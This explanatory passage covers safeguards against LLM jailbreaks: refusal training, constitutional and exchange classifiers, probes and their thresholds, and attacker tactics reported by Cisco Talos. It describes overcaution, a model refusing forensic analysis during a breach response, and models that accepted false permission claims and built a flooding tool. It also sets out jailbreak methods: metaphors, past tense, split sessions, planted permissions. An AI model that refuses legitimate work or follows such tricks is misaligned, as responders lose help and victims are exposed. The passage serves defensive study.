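Safety training can also include reasoning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusal to three open models: ordinary examples, examples with reasoning that justifies each decision, and training on preferred answers. The examples with reasoning changed how refusal worked inside all three models. But no method met all three of the researchers' goals: refusals that don't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

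Reasoning costs computing time on every request, including harmless ones. A model that writes *r* tokens of reasoning before an answer of *a* tokens produces

$$1+\frac{r}{a}$$

times as much text. For example, 300 tokens of reasoning before a 600-token answer add 50%.

The effect on wrongful refusals is harder to isolate, because a company's reasoning models usually differ from its older ones in many other ways. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by training two versions of a model that differ only in their safety training. One version learns to refuse harmful prompts, while the other learns "safe completion", which concentrates on whether the answer is safe. Like an answer screen, safe completion moves the decision away from the wording of the prompt, but the model makes the decision itself. The paper also compares o3 with GPT-5 Thinking,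 a more realistic but less controlled pair.

### Screening the answer

A classifier that checks a model's answers can catch a harmful one without interpreting the question. If a model responds to the baker's poem with a numbered recipe, even a classifier that was not trained on poetry can recognise the recipe.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that the team built at Anthropic. It starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For instance, it permits explaining school chemistry but forbids producing restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both kinds. The team then varies them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques, and trains classifiers on the result. Adding more kinds of variation generally helped the classifiers catch more attacks, so stylistic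 variety is useful in training a screen as well as a model.

One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token *t*, the answer classifier estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token for which

$$p_t>\tau$$

where *τ* is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold stops more harmful answers and more harmless ones. The system cannot take back text that the user has already seen, so it has to stop promptly. During testing, a fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised the alarm, and one attacker appeared to have beaten the system because of it.

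In automated tests with requests about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people competing for rewards, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

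Sharma and colleagues also tested the layers separately on a sample of those people's prompts. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

| Safeguards | Attack success rate, % |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Safety training | 14 |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2 |
| Safety training, prompt classifier and answer classifier | 0.5 |

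The prompt classifier made the biggest difference here, but the answer classifier could catch only what the prompt classifier missed. In a separate test on unfamiliar attacks, answer classifiers did better than prompt classifiers. Even with no safeguards (first row), only 16% of the prompts drew a detailed answer to the original question, probably because the attackers had changed the question's meaning while disguising it.

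Prompt filters can depend heavily on wording. The ones around OpenAI's o1 models stopped 78% of harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% of the past-tense versions. Image generators have a similar problem. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could not accurately detect metaphorical prompts that still produced sensitive pictures. This is a reason to check the picture as well as the prompt.

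Sharma and colleagues do not report a separate result for poems. Classifier screening may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave no unsafe answers to literary requests about weapons of mass destruction, but the humanities benchmark did not distinguish the models' own refusals from blocks by any external classifiers.

### When the answer stays figurative

A filter that screens answers can fail if the answer is as indirect as the question. A reply about joining "the hen's gold" to "the miller's snow" might pass for a poem unless the reader knows from the prompt that these are eggs and flour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past Anthropic's older system with metaphors, riddles and harmless-sounding names for chemicals.

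Their solution is an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. In tests against human attackers, the older design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts and the new one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. With so few failures, the difference could be due to chance. If the two designs were equally secure, the new one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. The new design also seemed harder to beat with a single method that worked on all eight test questions. Attackers found four such methods against the old design, after 27 hours on average, and one against the new design, after 100 hours.

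The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the older system. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, the same kind of simple classifier that Sorokoletova and colleagues trained on attention patterns. This one reads hidden states that the main model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing. It gives each token a score *z*, and in training the team averaged the last 16 scores before converting them into a probability of harm:

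$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k},\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar z_t}}$$

Averaging the scores keeps a single alarming word from stopping a harmless answer. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2. That token alone would give a probability of over 99.9% that the answer is harmful, but the average score is about −1.4, which gives 20%. In deployment, a running average has the same effect.

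If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Human attackers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions.

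Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported a year earlier. But their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, so most of that improvement does not come from the new design. The saving in computing is clearer, since the final system needs 3.5% of the extra computing the older one did. If the older one added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, as in the 2025 tests, the new one adds less than 1%.

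A probe may also suit figurative language better than a small separate classifier. If the main model interprets a metaphor correctly, its hidden states may reflect the meaning even when a weaker model would miss it. The probe also keeps running while the model writes its answer, which is when Chua and colleagues saw the harm signal return. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, and its results on weapons questions do not show how it would handle poems.

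Kadali and Papalexakis took the more drastic step of making a model skip the layers whose internal activity most clearly distinguished jailbreaks from harmless prompts. This blocked 78% of jailbreaks but changed the model's behaviour on 6% of harmless prompts. They tested it on only one model, which had 8 billion parameters and whose safety training had been removed.

Disguising an answer also makes it less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. Such errors add up over a long procedure. If a task has five steps and the model gets each one right independently at these rates, the whole procedure is right

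$$0.742^5\approx 22\%,\qquad 0.49^5\approx 3\%,\qquad 0.323^5\approx 0.4\%$$

of the time. Neither attack used metaphor in the answer, so the loss for a figurative reply could be larger or smaller. A metaphor does have a problem of its own, because it is better at naming things than at giving quantities. "Until the hearth glows" doesn't tell anyone to bake at 180 degrees, and an answer that adds the number is easier to recognise as a recipe.

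### What real attackers use

Researchers study poems and metaphors partly because they reveal how refusal works, but criminals can often use much simpler methods. In August 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompts and other files that attackers had accidentally left exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the material included prompt histories from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

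Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes attackers who most often just said they were allowed to do what they were asking about, for example because they owned the equipment. Others described the work as a security competition or as a hunt for bugs that companies pay people to report. Some split a risky task across several sessions, and some wrote blanket permissions into files the model would read. When a model refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored one. The paper describes no poems or sophisticated encoding.

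The closest thing to disguised wording was a platform whose builders used neutral verbs instead of openly malicious ones. This is more like euphemism than metaphor, and its success fits the evidence that alarming vocabulary matters.

Talos does not give a count for each tactic, and its sample is biased because it covers only computer crime and people careless enough to expose their files. Somebody seeking help with a weapon might face stricter safeguards and have more reason to disguise the request elaborately. The analysis shows that attackers often don't need literary prompts, but some may still use them.

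Screening answers helps less against false claims of permission. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but a program that floods a server with traffic may be a legitimate test if the user owns the server. In one of Talos's cases, a model built such a tool for somebody who claimed to be testing a home network, and objected only after the user mentioned a large number of Android televisions. The model could see the code throughout but had no way to check who owned the machines.

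In another case, the model warned that a mass mailing was close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up with the sender. When the user replied that the recipients had once been customers, the model accepted this without evidence and even offered an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

Stricter safeguards would also affect the people who respond to attacks. The Cisco Talos newsletter *The story behind the intelligence* reports that during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data, which delayed the response.
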